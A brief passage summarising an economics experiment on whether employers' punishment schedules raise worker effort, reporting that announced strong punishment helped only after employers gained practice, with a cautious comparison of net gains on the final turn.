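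Strong punishment worked only when employers announced it. Otherwise workers had to guess whether an employer would spend money to punish them after the work was done, and employers did punish less. Even strong, announced punishment raised effort clearly above the level without punishment only after employers had some practice. On their first turn, nearly half of their schedules punished the second level of effort in a way that discouraged it, and on their fifth and last turn about one in seven did. On that last turn, the gain after all costs was 35.2 points, against 19.4 without punishment, but this comparison rests on a single turn by 36 people in each group.
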